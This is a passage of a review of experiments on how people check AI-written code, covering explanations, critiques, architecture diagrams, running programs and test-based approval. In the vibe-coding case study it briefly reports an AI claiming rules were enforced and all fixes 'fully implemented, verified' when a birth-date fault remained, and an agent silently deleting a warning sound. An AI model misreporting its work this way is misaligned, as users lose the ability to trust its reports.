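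Raising the reward for each correct answer from one cent to 50 cents also reduced over-reliance. This supports the idea that people weigh effort against benefit, and suggests that results from poorly paid online participants may not apply to people with more at stake.

These are the best results for explanations, and they fit Fok and Weld's claim that explanations help by making an answer easier to verify. But the mazes were unusually favourable, because every wrong answer came with visible proof that it was wrong, and people needed no expertise to recognise a wall. A paragraph about a payment system gives the reader no such visible proof of an error.

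### Evidence, and arguments for both sides

People can check a factual claim against a source. In *Large Language Models Help Humans Verify Truthfulness*, Si, Goyal and colleagues (2023) asked 80 people to decide whether claims were true, such as one about how many spacecraft have visited Neptune. The claims were hard to judge because they came from a game in which people try to fool each other. Some groups saw passages from Wikipedia, an explanation by an early version of ChatGPT, or both. Another group saw one argument that the claim was true and another that it was false.

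People given the passages were right 73% of the time and people given the explanation 74%, compared with 59% for those who saw only the claim. On these figures, the explanation looks like the better aid, because people using it took about one minute per claim, compared with two and a half for those using the passages.

The picture changes when the results are divided according to whether the AI's explanation reached the right answer, as it did for 78% of the claims:

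| What people saw | People right when AI right | People right when AI wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Claim only | 61% | 49% |
| Passages | 79% | 54% |
| Explanation | 87% | 35% |
| Passages and explanation | 87% | 43% |
| Arguments for and against | 73% | 56% |

When the explanation was wrong, people who read it did worse than people who had no help. They spent about as long on wrong explanations as on right ones, so they don't seem to have noticed a problem. When people did reject a wrong explanation, it was most often because it contradicted itself. Each group had only 16 people, who each saw four or five wrong explanations, so the figures in the right-hand column are rough.

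Compared with a single explanation, arguments for both sides raised people's accuracy from 35% to 56% when the AI was wrong, but lowered it from 87% to 73% when the AI was right. If those rates held, two-sided arguments would give better overall accuracy only when the AI was right less than 60% of the time. One problem is that a model can argue well for a false claim. ChatGPT said that the baseball manager Joe Torre ranked third for wins when asked to defend that claim, but correctly put him fifth when asked to attack it.

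People can be more accurate overall with one aid than with another yet catch fewer of the AI's errors. If the AI were right 95% of the time and the rates in the table held, people with explanations would be right about 84% of the time and people with passages about 78%, even though those with passages would catch more errors. In the experiment itself, people with explanations were slightly less accurate than the AI.

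*Confirmation bias* (2025) studied this problem in people who knew that a model was usually, but not always, correct. The aids did not help overall, but arguments for both answers helped when the model was wrong, as in the experiment by Si and colleagues. In a second study, people did their own research online and became more confident in the system's answers, even the wrong ones. Access to evidence may not be enough if people use it to look for support for those answers.

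The same paper reanalysed data from earlier work with more hopeful conclusions about such aids. The people in that work probably succeeded partly because they knew things the models didn't, an advantage that shrinks as models improve.

Two models arguing against each other may help people judge an answer more accurately than one model defending it. Zhang and colleagues summarise experiments in which a judge hears either a debate or a single adviser, who must defend the wrong answer half the time. Judges were less accurate with the single adviser. When the judges were human, many errors arose because the adviser obscured the relevant evidence. A user who asks a coding assistant to justify its own program also hears only one side, although the assistant normally isn't trying to defend a wrong answer.

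### Marking the doubtful parts

A simpler aid marks the parts of an output that are most likely to be wrong. Language models produce text in small pieces called tokens and assign a probability to each, so one seemingly easy method is to highlight the tokens with the lowest probability.

In *Generation Probabilities Are Not Enough* (2023), 30 programmers worked with code suggestions that had no highlighting, highlighting based on generation probability, or highlighting of the tokens that a separate model predicted a programmer would be most likely to change. Programmers finished faster and made more targeted changes when the predicted edits were highlighted. Highlighting by probability alone gave no advantage, according to the summary in *HiLDe* (2025).

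A likely reason is that low probability is not the same as error. A model may assign low probability to a variable's name because many names would do, and high probability to `i != j` because programmers write it often. If the comparison is the mistake, highlighting low-probability code would direct the reader to the name instead. Predicted edits are closer to what the reader wants to know, but they require training a model that also works on code unlike its training examples.

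*Localized Calibrated Uncertainty in Code Language Models* (2025) uses a collection of faulty programs with small repairs to estimate the chance that each line or token needs changing. If the estimates are well calibrated, about one in five of the lines marked "20%" will need a change. This could help a reader decide which lines to check first, but it can't flag a requirement that the program leaves out, because there is no line to mark.

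The programmers in the 2023 experiment also wanted to know why a piece of code was marked. *HiLDe* describes a tool that helps answer this by highlighting the tokens where the model's uncertainty was high and showing what else the model might have written, with an explanation of the difference. For `has_close_elements`, seeing a choice between comparing values and comparing positions could alert a programmer to the problem, provided the model's uncertainty was high at that point.

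### Critiques

Unlike a highlight, a critique describes what is wrong. It also changes people's task from searching the whole program for faults to judging whether a particular complaint is justified.

Models often write better critiques than people do. In *LLM Critics Help Catch LLM Bugs*, McAleese and colleagues (2024) inserted bugs into code and compared critiques by two language models with critiques by paid contractors who knew Python. One of the models, CriticGPT, had special training for the task. Both models caught many more of the inserted bugs than the contractors did, and the contractors substantially preferred CriticGPT's critiques. The contractors typically spent 50 minutes on a task, but sometimes lacked the specialist knowledge the code required.

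This result shows that models can find faults that people miss, but not that people make better decisions after reading a critique, because a critique can also contain false complaints. Zhang and colleagues cite an earlier experiment by Saunders and colleagues in which model-written critiques helped people find flaws they would otherwise have missed.

*Deep Learning-based Code Reviews* (Tufano, Martin-Lopez and colleagues, 2024), the most direct test in code review, had less encouraging results. It analysed 72 reviews by 29 developers with an average of 11 years' programming experience. The programs ran from 75 to 528 lines and contained 48 planted issues, from wrong calculations to duplicated code. Developers worked without a starting review, with one by ChatGPT, or with one that listed every planted issue. The researchers wrote the complete review themselves but told the developers that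 an AI had written it.

| | No AI review | ChatGPT's review | Complete review |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average number of issues reported | 7.7 | 11.8 | 9.6 |
| Typical share of planted issues found | 50% | 50% | 100% |
| Different lines commented on by the whole group | 484 | 371 | 407 |

The developers kept most of ChatGPT's comments and reported more issues than people working alone. But the extra issues were mostly minor, and the developers found no more of the planted issues, which independent developers had rated as more serious. ChatGPT missed an error in one function, which converted numbers to hexadecimal using base 8 instead of 16.

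ChatGPT's reviews had listed 42% of the planted issues on average. If the developers had kept all of these and found half of the rest, as they did when working alone, they would have reached about 71%. They reached only 50%, which means they found roughly one in seven of the issues ChatGPT had missed. Some of those may have been hard for people too, but the drop from half is still large, and it fits with where the developers looked. Those who started from an AI review mostly commented on the places it had pointed out, while those working alone spread their comments more widely.

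The AI reviews saved no time either, even when they were complete, because the developers had to read each comment and check it against the code. The reviews also didn't make the developers more confident, although the under-specified comments in Kaufman and colleagues' experiment did. Tufano and colleagues think this may be because a list of problems does not help anyone understand the program.

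The developers in this experiment found as many planted issues with ChatGPT's review as without it. There were so few reviews that the result is compatible with the AI review either halving or doubling the odds of finding an issue. *Studying Quality Improvements Recommended via Manual and Automated Code Review* (2026) describes the AI review as counterproductive, which is a little too strong. The experiment does show well that an incomplete critique can narrow a reviewer's search.

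A similar effect may occur in the review of scientific papers. In *Peer review should constrain evaluative authority* (2026), four people rated a paper 5, 5, 5 and 6 after reading the same AI critique. The original reviewers had given it 3, 6, 6 and 8. Four ratings are weak evidence, but they are what one would expect if a shared critique makes people's judgements more alike.

Current models write much better code reviews than the ChatGPT of 2024. Farrag (2026), in *What Do Explanations and Fixes Add to LLM Code Review?*, had six models judge short Python and Java programs, sometimes asking only for a verdict and sometimes also for an explanation and a fix. With corrected labels, the models wrongly accepted about 1% of the faulty programs either way. Asking for an explanation and a fix raised the share of correct programs they rejected from 3.7% to 5.9%.

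If 10 of 100 programs are faulty, this means about two more false rejections, but the developer also gets about nine fixes that pass the tests. Acting on every complaint would still carry some risk, because some of the models' edits broke programs that were already correct.

In one review from Farrag's experiment, the model gave a useful critique of a function that was supposed to find the largest number that divides two others. It traced the function from 35 and 21 to 14 and 21, then showed that the next step would use 14 and 21 again, so the function would never finish. A developer can confirm this in a minute without trusting the model.

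The complaints were also right more often than they first appeared. Farrag looked for inputs that would break supposedly correct programs the models had rejected, and found defects in 79 programs that had passed an earlier audit. The experiment included no human readers, so it did not test whether people would believe the right complaints and dismiss the wrong ones. The programs were also short, and a critique of a large system may be less complete and harder to confirm.

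### Whether aids help or reassure

The mazes provide the strongest evidence that aids help. When checking was easy enough, people used the drawn route to catch errors, and nobody who saw the error marked in blue accepted it. Tufano and colleagues' complete reviews also support aids, since developers who received a full list of faults reported nearly all of them.

The argument that aids mainly reassure people rests on studies of wrong or incomplete aids. Si and colleagues' readers did worse with a wrong explanation than with nothing, and Kaufman and colleagues' programmers grew more confident with a comment that left something out. Bansal and colleagues found the same tendency with an earlier kind of AI, so it isn't limited to fluent language models.

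These results are compatible if people use an aid to check an output when that is easy, and otherwise treat the aid as a sign that the output is good. It is easy to see that a route passes through a wall, but hard to tell from a code comment alone that it omits a condition.

If better models wrote fewer bad comments and more complete critiques, these aids would do less harm, but they might not help more. Kaufman and colleagues' exact comments were accurate but brought no measurable improvement. Better critiques look more promising, because each correct one identifies a fault that the reader might never have found and can include an input that demonstrates it.

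The timing of an AI's help may also matter. Tufano and colleagues suggest showing an AI's review only after the human reviewer has submitted their own, so that it adds to the reviewer's search without narrowing it. They did not test this, but experiments on other decisions offer some support. *How Researchers Use and Verify AI Coding Assistants* (2026) cites a finding that people rely less on wrong advice if they have to engage with the task before seeing the AI's answer, though this takes more effort.

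Vasconcelos and colleagues note that measures of this kind also made people reject more of the AI's correct answers, and that participants performed best in the conditions they liked and trusted least. A company that chooses its aids by user preference may therefore choose badly. *Who Pays the Review Cost?* (2026) calls for studies of which kinds of evidence, including test logs, records of the reasons for a change, and reviews by other AIs, improve the review of AI-written pull requests.

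## Experiments: diagrams of generated software

The architecture diagram that Terry and colleagues suggested for the to-do app would show its parts as boxes and their connections as arrows. Diagrams become more appealing as programs grow, because a person can study eight boxes in a minute, much less time than it takes to read 8,000 lines of code.

### What a diagram shows and leaves out

*Collaborative LLM Agents for C4 Software Architecture Design Automation* (Szczepanik and Chudziak, 2025) describes the C4 model, a common scheme for drawing a program at four levels of detail. For a to-do app, the context level would show the whole app as one box, next to its users and any outside systems, such as an email service for reminders. The container level would show the separate parts that run code or store data, here a web page, a server program and a database. The component level shows the parts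 inside one container, which for the server program might be log-in, tasks and reminders. The code level shows the functions and classes inside a component.

Suppose that only the server program should change the database, because it first checks that a task belongs to the person asking. The container diagram looks like this:

```
Web page --> Server program --> Database
```

An AI then adds a "clear all" button and takes a shortcut:

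```
Web page --> Server program --> Database
    |                              ^
    +------------------------------+
```

The new arrow shows that the page can now change the database without the server's check, so a stranger might be able to delete somebody else's tasks. In the code, the same fault could be a single line in a file that nobody opened. Recognising the fault in the diagram still takes some knowledge, because some databases enforce their own access rules and a page can then write to them safely. The owner would need to ask whether this database does so before concluding that the arrow shows a fault.

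A diagram can't show that a program compares dates incorrectly. Suppose an app stores due dates as text and compares them character by character. On 30 September 2026, it marks a task due on 2 October as overdue, because "10/2/2026" sorts before "9/30/2026". A correct version would have the same boxes and arrows, since even a code-level diagram normally leaves out the conditions inside a function.

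Some missing features are easier to notice in a diagram than in code. If the to-do app never saves its tasks, for example, its diagram has no database. But a missing check inside the server program doesn't change the diagram.

### Diagrams of code that people wrote

Researchers were testing diagrams long before coding agents existed, mostly in the Unified Modeling Language (UML), a standard notation for software designs. *The impact of UML documentation on software maintenance* (2006) reports experiments at two sites in which people changed existing programs. UML diagrams could significantly improve the correctness and design of the changes when tasks were complex and people had got used to the notation, but the diagrams didn't save time.

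*A realistic empirical evaluation of the costs and benefits of UML* (2008) tested professional developers on a real system over a longer period. The functional correctness of their changes was 54% higher on average with UML diagrams than without. If the diagrams had no effect, a difference this large would occur by chance about three times in 100. The developers with diagrams took 14% longer because they had to keep the diagrams up to date, but that difference could easily be chance.

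The kind of diagram matters too. *Studying the effect of UML-based models on source-code comprehensibility* (Scanniello, 2015) combined 12 experiments, with 333 observations in total. Diagrams from the design phase, which describe the program, helped people understand the code and saved them time. Diagrams from the earlier analysis phase, which describe the problem the program should solve, made people slower and worse at understanding the code, so even a diagram without errors can make code harder to understand.

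These experiments mostly tested whether people could understand or change a program, which is a different task from deciding whether to accept one. Schneider, Díaz Ferreyra and colleagues (2024) studied a task closer to that decision in *How Dataflow Diagrams Impact Software Security Analysis*. They had 24 master's students answer six questions about the structure and security of a program, such as whether certain connections used encryption. Each student did this for two similar programs, once with the code and a short description, and once with a dataflow diagram as well. A dataflow diagram shows where information enters a system, where it goes and where it is stored. A tool called Code2DFD extracted the diagrams from the code automatically, and each item in them had a reference to the code that justified it.

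| | Code and description | With diagram as well |
|---|---|---|
| Average score for answers (out of 9) | 4.79 | 6.75 |
| Average score for evidence (out of 9) | 3.08 | 2.71 |
| Average time | 34 min | 35 min |

The gain in correct answers is large and unlikely to be due to chance. It was greatest when students had to list the services that a given service connects to, an answer they could copy straight from the diagram. None of the questions were about the logic inside a service.

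With the diagram, the students answered correctly more often, but they were no better at pointing to the code that proved each answer, which they also had to do. If the diagram had been inaccurate, the same way of working would have given them wrong answers. Students who said they often used the references to the code scored about four times as high for evidence as the others, though perhaps the more careful students chose to use them.

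### A diagram beside the conversation

*Vibe-GUIDE* (Chou, Choudhuri and colleagues, 2026) presents a coding tool that keeps a diagram of the project on the screen next to the conversation with a coding agent. When a developer opens a project, the tool sends the project's files to a language model, Claude Sonnet 4.6, which divides the program into modules by what they do, regardless of which folders the files are in. The model also describes each module's features and the relationships between modules. In an expense tracker, one module might be "Duplication & Transfer Detection". The prompt sets a limit of eight modules to keep the diagram readable.

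The model also records which files and functions belong to each element of the diagram. The tool uses this record to follow the coding agent, which runs separately. While the agent reads or edits a file, the matching module blinks. Modules the agent has changed stay highlighted until the developer's next request. If the model has assigned a file to the wrong module, the wrong module will blink.

After a change, the diagram model receives the new code and the old diagram, so that it can add what is new and leave the rest alone. A tracker lists the elements the agent has added, modified or removed. Developers can click on a module to see its features, or on an arrow to read a sentence about how the connection works. They can also ask where something happens in the program, or request a change from within the diagram.

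Chou and colleagues tested the tool with 16 developers, 15 of whom used AI coding tools several times a day. They randomly assigned eight to the full tool and eight to a version without the diagram. Each developer had 15 minutes for each of three tasks on a copy of Python-Markdown, a program that converts lightly marked-up text into web pages. Each task built on the one before and came with a set of tests.

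Afterwards, the developers took a test of how well they understood the program. They could still look at the project and at the diagram, if they had one, but could no longer question the agent. Three runs of a language model marked the answers, and a fourth settled the few cases where the marks differed. None of the runs was given information about which group an answer came from. No person independently marked the answers.

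| | With diagram | Chat only |
|---|---|---|
| Median score on the features they had built (out of 16) | 6.0 | 5.5 |
| Group's points for relationships between parts | 37 | 27 |
| Group's points for exact code locations | 7 | 17 |
| Median time, task 1 | 10.1 min | 9.5 min |
| Median time, task 2 | 10.3 min | 14.5 min |
| Median time, task 3 | 9.6 min | 11.9 min |
| Median trust in the agent (4 to 20) | 17 | 18 |

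Both groups earned 44 points in total for the features they had built, so the diagram didn't improve overall understanding. Developers with the diagram knew more about how the parts fit together and less about where things were in the code. Chou and colleagues point out that a person can find a forgotten location by searching, but may have to read several files to work out a relationship.

Even this shift is uncertain. Over the whole test, the chance that a developer with the diagram outscored one without it on relationships was 45 percentage points higher than the chance of the reverse, but the plausible range runs from 15 points lower to 81 points higher. Some developers may also have read the relationships off the diagram, which was still on the screen.

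The groups differed most clearly in their pace of work. The chat-only group took a median of 4.5 minutes longer on the later tasks than on the first, while the times of the group with the diagram hardly changed. Chou and colleagues think the diagram may have helped developers carry their understanding from one task to the next, but they hadn't planned this comparison, and it was one of many. Developers in both groups also said they had pasted the task description into the agent, so some of the variation may come from how long the agent took.

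### Looking at a change and finding a fault

The Vibe-GUIDE study can't show whether the diagram helped anyone catch faults, because Chou and colleagues planted none and all 48 attempts passed their tests. Developers with the diagram trusted the results slightly less, but that isn't clearly an improvement, since those results had all passed.

The records show that the diagram named changed modules after 19 updates, and that after nine of them the developer opened or searched for an affected module before making another request. To check correctness, the developers wanted something other than the diagram, such as tests the agent couldn't see or a diff (a line-by-line list of changes). All eight admitted accepting some changes without really checking them.

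Looking at the right box is only one step towards catching a fault. In an invented example, the model draws the unwanted arrow to the database 80% of the time, the owner looks at that part of the diagram half the time, and an owner who looks recognises the fault 60% of the time. The owner then catches 0.8 × 0.5 × 0.6 = 24% of such faults. If only one fault in five is a kind a diagram can show, the owner catches about 5% of all faults this way. Because these rates multiply, an aid could visibly change where people look but hardly change how many faults they catch.

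Some developers use diagrams to find faults in generated code. When a pull request is large, one developer interviewed in *Human oversight of agentic systems in practice* (2026) has the agent draw the data flow of the whole request to check that the main components are there and correctly connected. Sahni, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Rasoi*, built a tool for this kind of check. After a coding agent edits a project, the tool shows a C4 diagram that marks what the agent added, modified or removed. Twelve developers used it for a week on their own projects.

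One developer had asked an agent to make an Android accessibility service "more robust". The diagram compared the new version with the old one and showed that something was missing, and the developer discovered that the agent had deleted a sound that warned users. A diagram of the new version alone would not have shown the deletion. Another developer asked for a web app to be split into modules, became suspicious when the diagram showed no new boxes, and found that the code was broken when they ran it. A third found that an agent extending a machine-learning project had failed to update the evaluation script.

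These are genuine problems in real projects, which short laboratory tasks rarely include. But nobody counted the faults the developers missed, and the study had no comparison group, so the developers might have found the same problems by reading an ordinary diff or running the program.

Ten of the 12 developers said the tool made them more confident in their own understanding, while two said it increased their trust in the agent. Sahni and colleagues regard confidence in one's own understanding as the right kind, and it does seem healthier than blind faith in the agent. Still, the programmers who judged assertions with incomplete comments were also more confident, but no more accurate.

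### How accurate generated diagrams are

A diagram that leaves out the unwanted arrow may be worse than no diagram, just as wrong explanations were worse than none in the fact-checking experiment by Si and colleagues. The largest test of accuracy is *LLM-based Automated Architecture View Generation* (Sathvika, Dhar and Vaidhyanathan, 2026). The researchers took 340 open-source projects that already had an architecture diagram, had a model summarise the code, and asked for a new diagram based on the summary. The 13 combinations of model and method they tried produced 4,137 valid diagrams, about 94% of the attempts.

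The pictures were much less successful as descriptions. A language model compared them with the projects' own diagrams and judged between 74% and 88% of them seriously incomplete, depending on the combination. Two of the researchers then rated diagrams for 22 of the projects without knowing which method had produced them:

| Method | Accurate | Partly accurate | Inaccurate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Instructions only (Claude 3.5 Sonnet) | 5% | 47% | 47% |
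| One example (DeepSeek V2.5) | 18% | 41% | 41% |
| Ten examples (Claude 3.5 Sonnet) | 5% | 40% | 55% |
| Claude Code, a general coding agent | 0% | 9% | 91% |
| ArchView, the researchers' own agent | 18% | 41% | 41% |

Sathvika and colleagues give ArchView's accuracy as about 59%, which includes partly accurate diagrams. Only 18% fully met the standard, and with 22 projects the true share could be between about 5% and 40%. ArchView's advantage over a prompt with one example was in choosing a suitable level of detail. Claude Code tended to draw too many small components from the code.

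These results probably make current models look worse than they are. The models date from 2024 and worked from summaries, which may have left out connections they needed to draw. The existing diagrams were also an imperfect standard, because a program can have several good diagrams and the existing one may be out of date. Sathvika and colleagues cite an analysis of 15,000 architecture diagrams that found projects never updated three-quarters of them.

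People's own diagrams aren't reliably accurate either. *Code2Figure* (2026) compared the figures in 550 research papers with the code their authors released, and found that the code contradicted claims in 31.5% of the figures.

In *CIAO*, De Luca, Santilli and colleagues (2026) gave a newer model, GPT-5, the code itself with the comments removed. The model wrote a description of the program's architecture, including several diagrams, in about three minutes and for $1.19 on average. Twenty-two developers each judged the description of a project they had contributed to.

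The developers' overall opinion was favourable, and 18 of the 22 agreed that the diagram of the program's main components was correct. But in their written comments, they complained most often about errors in diagrams, which had 32 mentions. The next most common complaint, about the description of how the program is deployed, had 14. One developer's class diagram omitted some of the classes, and another's deployment diagram had arrows that shouldn't have been there. The developers also named diagrams as valuable more often than anything else, with 13 mentions.

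One developer could complain several times, so the number of mentions isn't the number of faulty diagrams. De Luca and colleagues measured opinions, and 20 of the 22 developers were researchers or doctoral students. A more basic problem is that the developers already knew their projects. They could spot missing classes from memory, but someone who has just received a generated program has nothing to compare the diagram with.

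Studies of other diagrams report similar errors. *Large Language Models for Software Engineering Diagrams* (Rahmanian, Sami and Yu, 2026), a review of 64 papers, lists invented elements among the common problems, although most of those papers start from written descriptions instead of code.

### Diagrams drawn by rules and by models

A tool like Code2DFD searches the code for particular patterns, such as a call from one service to another, and draws an arrow when it finds one. Its rules can be wrong or incomplete, and it may miss a connection that the program sets up only while running. But it won't draw an arrow merely because most programs of that kind have one, as a language model might.

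Diagrams made by rules tend to be crowded. *Are forward designed or reverse-engineered UML diagrams more helpful for code maintenance?* (2013) notes that diagrams recovered from code contain more detail than those people draw when designing a program. Caivano (2015), under the same title, reports a later series of experiments and recommends the designers' diagrams, partly because participants thought these gave them a better understanding of the system. The participants were undergraduates working with small systems.

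A model can simplify a diagram by leaving out detail and naming the parts in terms a user understands, but this can also hide a fault. If it puts the to-do app's page and database into one module called "Tasks", the page's direct write to the database happens inside that module, so the diagram has no arrow for it. The owner can't see the problem, even though nothing in the diagram is false.

One compromise would be to let a model group and name the parts, and let fixed rules draw the arrows between them. *Code2Figure* argues for a similar combination in research figures, which should be as faithful as diagrams taken from code and as well organised as those based on a paper. References from each arrow to the relevant code would also help if people followed them.

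Comparing versions is harder when a model draws the diagram, because it may describe unchanged code differently the second time. Vibe-GUIDE reduces this risk within a session by giving the model its previous diagram, but reopening a project can produce different names and captions, and Chou and colleagues didn't measure how much the division into modules varies. In Rasoi, the coding agent that edits the program also draws the diagram, so it may repeat a misunderstanding there. One of the developers saw a highlighted module that they thought the agent shouldn't have changed. They would have had to read the code to find out whether the agent had changed the module or only drawn it differently.

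### Open questions

None of these studies gave people generated programs with known faults and compared how many they caught with and without a diagram. Nor did any measure how often a diagram leads people to reject a sound program. Sahni and colleagues say their study can't separate the value of the diagrams from that of simpler aids, such as ordinary diffs or written summaries. *Towards Actionable Visualization* (2026) argues that AI-generated code needs its own research on software diagrams, because nobody wrote it with a human reader in mind.

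A direct test could use the to-do app with both faults (the page that writes to the database and the wrong date comparison). Some people would get an accurate diagram, some a diagram without the unwanted arrow, and some no diagram. The first fault would show how much an accurate diagram helps and how much an inaccurate one misleads. The date comparison would show whether a tidy diagram discourages people from looking for faults it can't show. It might, because the reviewers in Tufano and colleagues' study mostly kept to the places an AI review had pointed out.

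These studies also didn't include people who can't program. Both Sahni et al. and Chou et al. recruited developers who already used coding agents and could read the code when a diagram confused them. Someone who can't read the code would have to trust the diagram, test the program or ask someone else.

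## Experiments: running and testing the output

A diagram shows how the parts of a program fit together, but people can often judge what the program does by running it, without reading any code.

### From code to a working page

Cristina Mancas, a primary school teacher in Bucharest with no software development experience, wanted an app for managing school trips. *Vibe Coding with Google AI Studio Case Study* (Mancas and Mancas, 2026) describes how she wrote most of the specification, in Romanian, and the AI built a working web app from it in about seven minutes.

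According to the specification, the app should accept only pupils born after 2013. A single line of HTML, the language of web pages, could express this rule:

```
<input type="date" min="2014-01-01">
```

The line means little to somebody who doesn't know HTML. In a browser, it becomes a date box with a calendar that blocks dates before 2014. Anyone can open the calendar and see within seconds that the limit seems to work.

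In most browsers, though, a line like this limits only the dates the user can pick from the calendar. The user can still type 3 May 1950 into the box. The browser marks the date as out of range, but a script that doesn't check for that mark will still save the date.

The school app had a fault of this kind. *Recursively Testing and Vibe Debugging a Google AI Studio Generated Vibe-Coded Database* (Mancas and Mancas, 2026) reports that the app's calendar blocked early birth dates, but users could type in any date, even one in the future. A teacher who always used the calendar would not have noticed. The AI's summary had listed the birth date rule among those the app enforced.

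Mancas and Mancas reported this fault with more than 20 others, and asked for every rule to apply however the user entered the data. Ten minutes later they had a new version and a message that all their requests were "fully implemented, verified and successfully compiled". Users could still type a birth date in the year 1 in that version.

### What a successful run establishes

A successful run shows that one version of a program produced a particular result from particular inputs and data. The user still has to decide whether that result is right.

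People usually want to conclude more than this from a run, and sometimes they can. If the calendar rejects a date in 2012, it will almost certainly reject one in 2011, because the same code handles both. But a typed date may go through different code, so the calendar's result is poor evidence of what happens when someone types a date. A user who sees only the page cannot tell which cases share code.

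Some qualities barely show in ordinary use. The first two rows of this table describe faults that Mancas and Mancas found in the school app, and the other rows describe hypothetical faults.

| Quality | What casual use shows | A check that would reveal more |
|---|---|---|
| Unusual inputs | The calendar refuses early dates | Type in an early date |
| Backups | The app saves a backup file | Open the file in the program it is meant for |
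| Security | Teachers see only their own pupils | Request other pupils' records directly |
| Behaviour under load | The page responds quickly to one person | Have many people save changes at once |
| Maintainability | Almost nothing | Change a rule and count the places to edit |

A page that shows only one teacher's pupils may have received every pupil's record and hidden the rest, in which case anyone who inspects the page's data can read them all. Other faults appear only when several people use the software at once, so one person testing alone won't see them. For example, if two teachers open the same trip and each add a pupil, the second to save may erase the first one's change.

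Maintainability, or how easily people can change a program later, may have no effect on how the program runs. One program may store the minimum age in a single place while another repeats it in twelve. Both behave identically until the school changes the age and somebody updating the second program misses one of the twelve places.

### Votes on running programs

In *BigCodeArena*, Zhuo, Jin and colleagues (2025) built a website that lets people compare AI-written programs by using them. A visitor types a request and two anonymous models each write a program. The site runs both programs and waits until both are ready before showing them side by side, so that a faster model has no advantage. Visitors can try the programs, edit the code and ask for changes before they vote.

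In one of their examples, somebody asks for a photo gallery. Both models' code looks reasonable, and it is hard to tell which is better by reading it. When the programs run, one shows an attractive grid of pictures and the other is plainly worse.

Over five months, the site collected 14,123 conversations involving ten models. Zhuo and colleagues removed conversations that had fewer than two rounds of requests or in which no code ran, which left 4,731 votes. Some of the votes came from 15 recruited volunteers with programming experience.

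Zhuo and colleagues argue that people need to see code run to judge it reliably. They can't test this with the votes they kept, which all came from conversations in which the code had run. They did not compare these votes with those of people who saw only the code.

They measured the gain in AI judges by having 15 models predict how people had voted, first from the code alone and then with the programs' output and screenshots as well. Thirteen models became more accurate, by 1.7 to 9.2 percentage points. The most accurate of these, Qwen2.5-VL-72B, rose from 58.7% to 66.2%. The other two became less accurate, one falling from 57.3% to 46.8%.

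"Accurate" here means agreeing with people who had also seen the programs run. If those people voted for an attractive page without noticing that it leaked private data, an AI judge that chose the same page would count as correct.

Most people tried the programs only briefly. Of 5,557 recorded sessions across the whole site, 72% lasted 30 seconds or less and 5.5% lasted more than two minutes. One user who had asked for an event planner picked a date and time, entered a video link and a placeholder name, and checked that the form worked. The user then called the design boring and asked for emojis and brighter colours. The test was a sensible check of the main function, but it could easily have missed a fault like the one in the school app.

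To check the quality of the votes, two experienced programmers rejudged 470 of the comparisons, running every program and taking up to ten minutes per comparison. One agreed with the original votes 80.4% of the time and the other 86.0%, and they agreed with each other 83.2% of the time. A short trial therefore seems enough to identify the program people would prefer after a longer one. Nobody had established which programs contained hidden faults, so the agreement doesn't show that the voters or the programmers would have found them.

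Lee reports near-even splits for 41% of the pairs of models in BigCodeArena, compared with 17.6% in Chatbot Arena. Lee's explanation is that besides caring whether code works, people judge its readability, efficiency and design, and that running the program doesn't settle which of these matters most.

There are other possible explanations. BigCodeArena used ten leading models, which may have been close in quality. Lee also included BigCodeArena pairs with as few as ten decisive votes, but only Chatbot Arena pairs with at least 200. Lee notes that Chatbot Arena pairs with a clear winner tended to attract more votes. Lee's count of 66 BigCodeArena pairs is also puzzling, because ten models can form only 45.

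Even if the 41% is right, voters may not have struggled to choose, since one model may write better games and the other better web pages. The experts' agreement with the original votes suggests that many of the choices were fairly clear.

### Watching the values as a program runs

A program's final output doesn't show how the program reached it. Live programming tools display the values inside a program next to each line of code, and update them whenever somebody edits the code. *Validating AI-Generated Code with Live Programming* (Ferdowsi, Huang and colleagues, 2023) tested whether these tools help people judge AI-written Python.

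The study recruited 17 people, nearly all of them students. Eight had the live display. The other nine could run the code but had to add print commands to see intermediate values. In each of two tasks, participants had ten minutes to choose from five AI suggestions and repair the code if necessary.

One task was to find the most common pair of neighbouring letters in a text, choosing the alphabetically first pair if there was a tie. None of the five suggestions did this correctly. In the text "tagtag", for example, "ta" and "ag" both occur twice, so the answer should be "ag". A program that ignores the rule about ties might return "ta", which looks right because no pair is more common. A live display would also show the counts:

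```
{"ta": 2, "ag": 2, "gt": 1}
```

Now the tie is easy to see. Five of the eight people with the display found the fault by noticing equal counts like these, and the other three found it by reading the code or trying their own examples.

Three of the nine people without the display accepted a wrong program. One never ran the code, while the other two ran a single suggestion on the text provided and missed the tie. One of those two had relied partly on an incorrect comment that the code resolved ties alphabetically.

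In the other task, which used a table of data about dogs, three people without the display ran out of time before they finished judging the suggestions. All six failures in the experiment were therefore among people without the display. In each task, three of the nine people without the display failed and none of the eight with it did, a difference that could easily be due to chance (p = 0.206).

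The six failures came from five people. If the display made no difference, a split as uneven as five of nine people in one group and none of eight in the other would occur about three times in 100. This result is more encouraging, but Ferdowsi and colleagues did not plan the comparison, and it combines running out of time with accepting a wrong program as if they were the same kind of failure.

People with the display reported less mental effort on the dog task but not on the letter task. All of them found the fault in the letter task, and many then spent their time trying to repair it. The display can reveal a fault only if the input is suitable. In the text "tagta", only "ta" occurs twice, so the counts would not reveal that the program mishandles ties.

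### Approving tests in place of code

A live display still requires people to follow the code. In *LLM-Based Test-Driven Interactive Code Generation*, Fakhoury, Lahiri and colleagues (2024) asked people to judge tests before they looked at the code. Each test gives an input and the output the program should return. Their system, TiCoder, uses a model to write several candidate programs and several tests. The user sees a test and says whether the expected output is right, and TiCoder discards the programs that conflict with the answer.

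TiCoder chooses the test that divides the remaining programs most evenly. If a programs pass a test and b programs fail it, the test's score is

min(a, b) / max(a, b)

A test that half the programs pass scores 1, and a test that all of them pass scores 0. If the programs split evenly, either answer removes half of them, so four answers could reduce 16 programs to one.

*Intent Formalization* (2026), a later paper on the same approach, gives the example of a request for the elements that two lists share. The request doesn't specify whether the result for [1, 2, 2] and [2, 2, 3] should be [2] or [2, 2]. A user can settle this by approving or rejecting one test, even if they hadn't thought of the question when they wrote the request.

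In the experiment, 15 people (nine from universities and six from industry) each did three short Python tasks. For each task, GPT-3.5 had supplied four faulty programs, and the researchers added a correct one. Participants had to say which program, if any, was correct. They used a different assistant for each task. With one, they saw all five programs. With another, they first approved or rejected two tests. With the third, they supplied the outputs for the tests' inputs.

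| | Programs only | Approve or reject tests | Supply outputs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Correct answers | 40% | 84% | 64% |
| Average time | 328 s | 284 s | 254 s |
| Mental load (0 to 100) | 45 | 28 | 30 |

The gain from approving tests was statistically significant, but the gain from supplying outputs and the differences in time were not. Both kinds of test significantly reduced mental load.

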